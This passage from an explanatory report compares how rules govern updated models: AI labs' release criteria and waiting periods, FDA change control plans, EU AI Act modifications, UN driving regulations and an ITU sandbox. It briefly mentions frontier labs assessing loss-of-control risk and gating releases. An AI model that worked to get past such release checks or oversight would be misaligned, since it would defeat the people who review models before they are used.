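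*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also points out that two upgraded models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The first objection is sound, though it doesn't show that the safeguards are adequate or that Anthropic is holding nothing back.

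Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. A waiting period sets no standard that the model must meet, so it helps only if people use the time for testing. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of requiring a wait before a new model is used. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast. The result is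 disappointing for someone who wants to slow AI down, but encouraging for a company deciding whether to spend two more weeks on tests.

### How the FDA approves updates in advance

Makers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, normally have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before they make a significant change to a device. This is slow for a model that the maker wants to retrain several times a year. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

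The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on plans for AI software divides them into three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists specific changes. They must be few enough and clear enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.
- **A modification protocol.** For each change, the maker states how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and install the update. The protocol includes the acceptance criteria.
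- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, compared with the device without any of the changes.

Suppose a program flags suspected bleeding on brain scans, and the version the FDA authorised finds 92 percent of cases. The maker wants to retrain it with scans from more hospitals and make it work with two new types of scanner, so it lists both changes. The protocol might call for a test on 300 new scans with confirmed bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. It would also set out who decides which scans show bleeding and how the maker will keep the test scans from the people retraining the model.

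To pass, a new version might need a one-sided 95 percent lower limit above 88 percent for the share of cases found. A version that found 276 of the 300 cases would pass, with a lower limit of about 89.4 percent, while one that found 270 would fail, with a lower limit of about 87.2 percent. This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 4 points against the authorised version. The plan would also need a cap on false alarms, since a program that flagged every scan would find all the bleeding.

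Because the 88 percent mark stays fixed, small losses can't add up without limit, as they can when each version only has to come close to the last. The law prevents a similar decline from one product to the next. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the new one has to be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA cleared, not to a version later changed under the plan.

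Changes that look safe separately can do harm in combination, as in the GPT-4o update, so it is important to assess them all together. For instance, retraining might make the program more sensitive to fine detail, and sharper images from the new scanners could then cause many false alarms.

If a version fails, the maker is expected to record the failure and not install that version. A change outside the plan falls under the normal rules, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. In 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued joint principles that call for a way to stop or reverse a change that doesn't meet its performance criteria.

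The FDA reviews the test protocol once instead of reviewing each updated model. The maker then runs the tests itself and keeps records that inspectors can examine. This saves both of them time, but a weakness in the protocol affects every later update. Public summaries are supposed to describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. The full protocol is usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding it is.

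To find out whether the plans work, researchers would need to know how many versions failed their tests and how the others performed in hospitals. The guidance doesn't require makers to publish either figure.

### Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

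Some systems continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A lender could, for example, document that its model will update every month from new repayment records, how far the model's behaviour may change, and how the lender will check that it stays within those limits.

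The main difference from the FDA's system is that, for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including lending, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can write and accept its own plan for future changes. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

Providers must test against measures and thresholds that they define in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set those thresholds or require a new version to perform better than the old one. A retrained lending model could turn down more good applicants than its predecessor and still comply. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, but the Act doesn't specifically require a return to the previous version. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so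 there is no record of how well they work.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how, before deploying a model, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI says its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

### A simulated human driver as the standard

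In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, and the standard for them is a competent and careful human driver. The United States doesn't apply these regulations, so they didn't govern Waymo's updates.

For some dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in, the regulation describes this driver numerically. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow down. The automated system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver would have avoided.

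This standard is absolute because it doesn't depend on the software already in the car. Every maker has to meet the same target, which doesn't drop if one approved system is poor. But if the current software avoids many crashes that a careful human couldn't, an update could lose that advantage and still meet the standard.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle maker to have an approved system for managing software updates and to determine before each update whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval. If installation of an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or a safe state. This requirement doesn't protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

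A newer UN regulation, written for automated driving systems in general, relies more on safety cases. It adds audits of how the maker manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on performance after sale. Of these, only the reports could reveal a very rare fault, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave.

### A sandbox for telecom networks

Telecom operators use machine learning for jobs such as predicting traffic and deciding how much capacity each part of a network needs. A bad model could disrupt calls for thousands of people. ITU-T Y.3181, a 2022 standard from the International Telecommunication Union, specifies a machine-learning sandbox, separate from the live network, where the operator can train and test a model and see its effects on a simulated network.

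A candidate model might switch off lightly used transmitters at night to save electricity. The operator's management software runs it in the sandbox with simulated transmitters and data like the live network's. The software then measures the electricity saved and the calls dropped, which the operator uses to decide whether to install the model. The standard defines the components and the connections between them, so equipment from different suppliers can work together.

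The ITU standard lets the operator set the pass mark and doesn't require the candidate to beat the incumbent, so an operator can comply and still promote a worse model. Compliance also doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate. If simulated callers never all phone at once, the sandbox won't show how the energy-saving model handles the surge in calls after a midnight earthquake. Like other ITU recommendations, the standard is voluntary unless national law adopts it.

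| Rules | Measured against | Who sets the pass mark | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework and stages | An absolute bar for severe risk | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside testers for its strongest models | It withholds the model or stops training |
| FDA change control plan | Criteria in the plan, with the authorised device as the baseline | The maker, with the FDA's approval | The FDA checks the plan, the maker each update | The maker doesn't install the update |
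| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act's requirements | Mostly the provider | The provider or an outside body | The provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system |
| UN Regulations 157 and 156 | A careful human driver | The regulation | An approval authority | No approval, and the old version or a safe state after a failed installation |
| ITU-T Y.3181 | Whatever the operator chooses | The operator | The operator | The operator decides |

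None of these rules generally requires a new model to perform better than the approved one. Regulators have a good reason for this. A maker may need to replace a model that works well but has a security hole, and requiring proof of better performance would leave the hole open longer. A company that wants its system to improve has to add its own requirement that a new model perform better.

### Should the criteria be fixed in advance?

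A company is under the most pressure to lower its standards when a finished model is waiting for release. Criteria set before then make the standards harder to lower and let an outsider check the decision. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind.

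The criteria for using a new model go out of date. According to eWeek, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its safety rules were outdated and said it was preparing a new version. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several established practices, particularly because risks now appear during development. The institute is helping to develop best practice but isn't seeking to make any of it compulsory.

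The measure used to set a threshold can also become a poor indicator of capability. OpenAI wants to base capability limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next words in a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

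Makers also have an incentive to choose easy criteria. If the maker in the brain-scan example had persuaded the FDA to accept a lower limit of 80 percent instead of 88, a version that really finds only 85 percent of cases would pass about three times in four. The maker would have followed its plan, even though the new version would miss nearly twice as many cases as the authorised one.

Repeated attempts weaken even a strict criterion, so a plan should also limit their number or divide an error budget among them.

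A company can set its criteria before testing and still deal with those that become outdated. It can give the criteria an expiry date and let reviewers add reasons to reject a candidate after seeing the results, but never reasons to accept one. Added reasons to reject may block some good models, but they can't cause a bad one to be accepted. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to stop a release on qualitative evidence alone is an example of this approach.

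To keep the criteria from being too easy, someone outside the laboratory needs authority over the pass mark. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that government agencies or authorised third parties test models and be able to block those with unacceptable risks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

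There is much less evidence about whether these rules work than about what they require. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a laboratory's review can stop a model that does better than its predecessor in some respects, but not how often reviews let an unsafe model through. An outside assessor could begin to find out by comparing the scores and thresholds behind past decisions to accept or reject models with what later happened in use.
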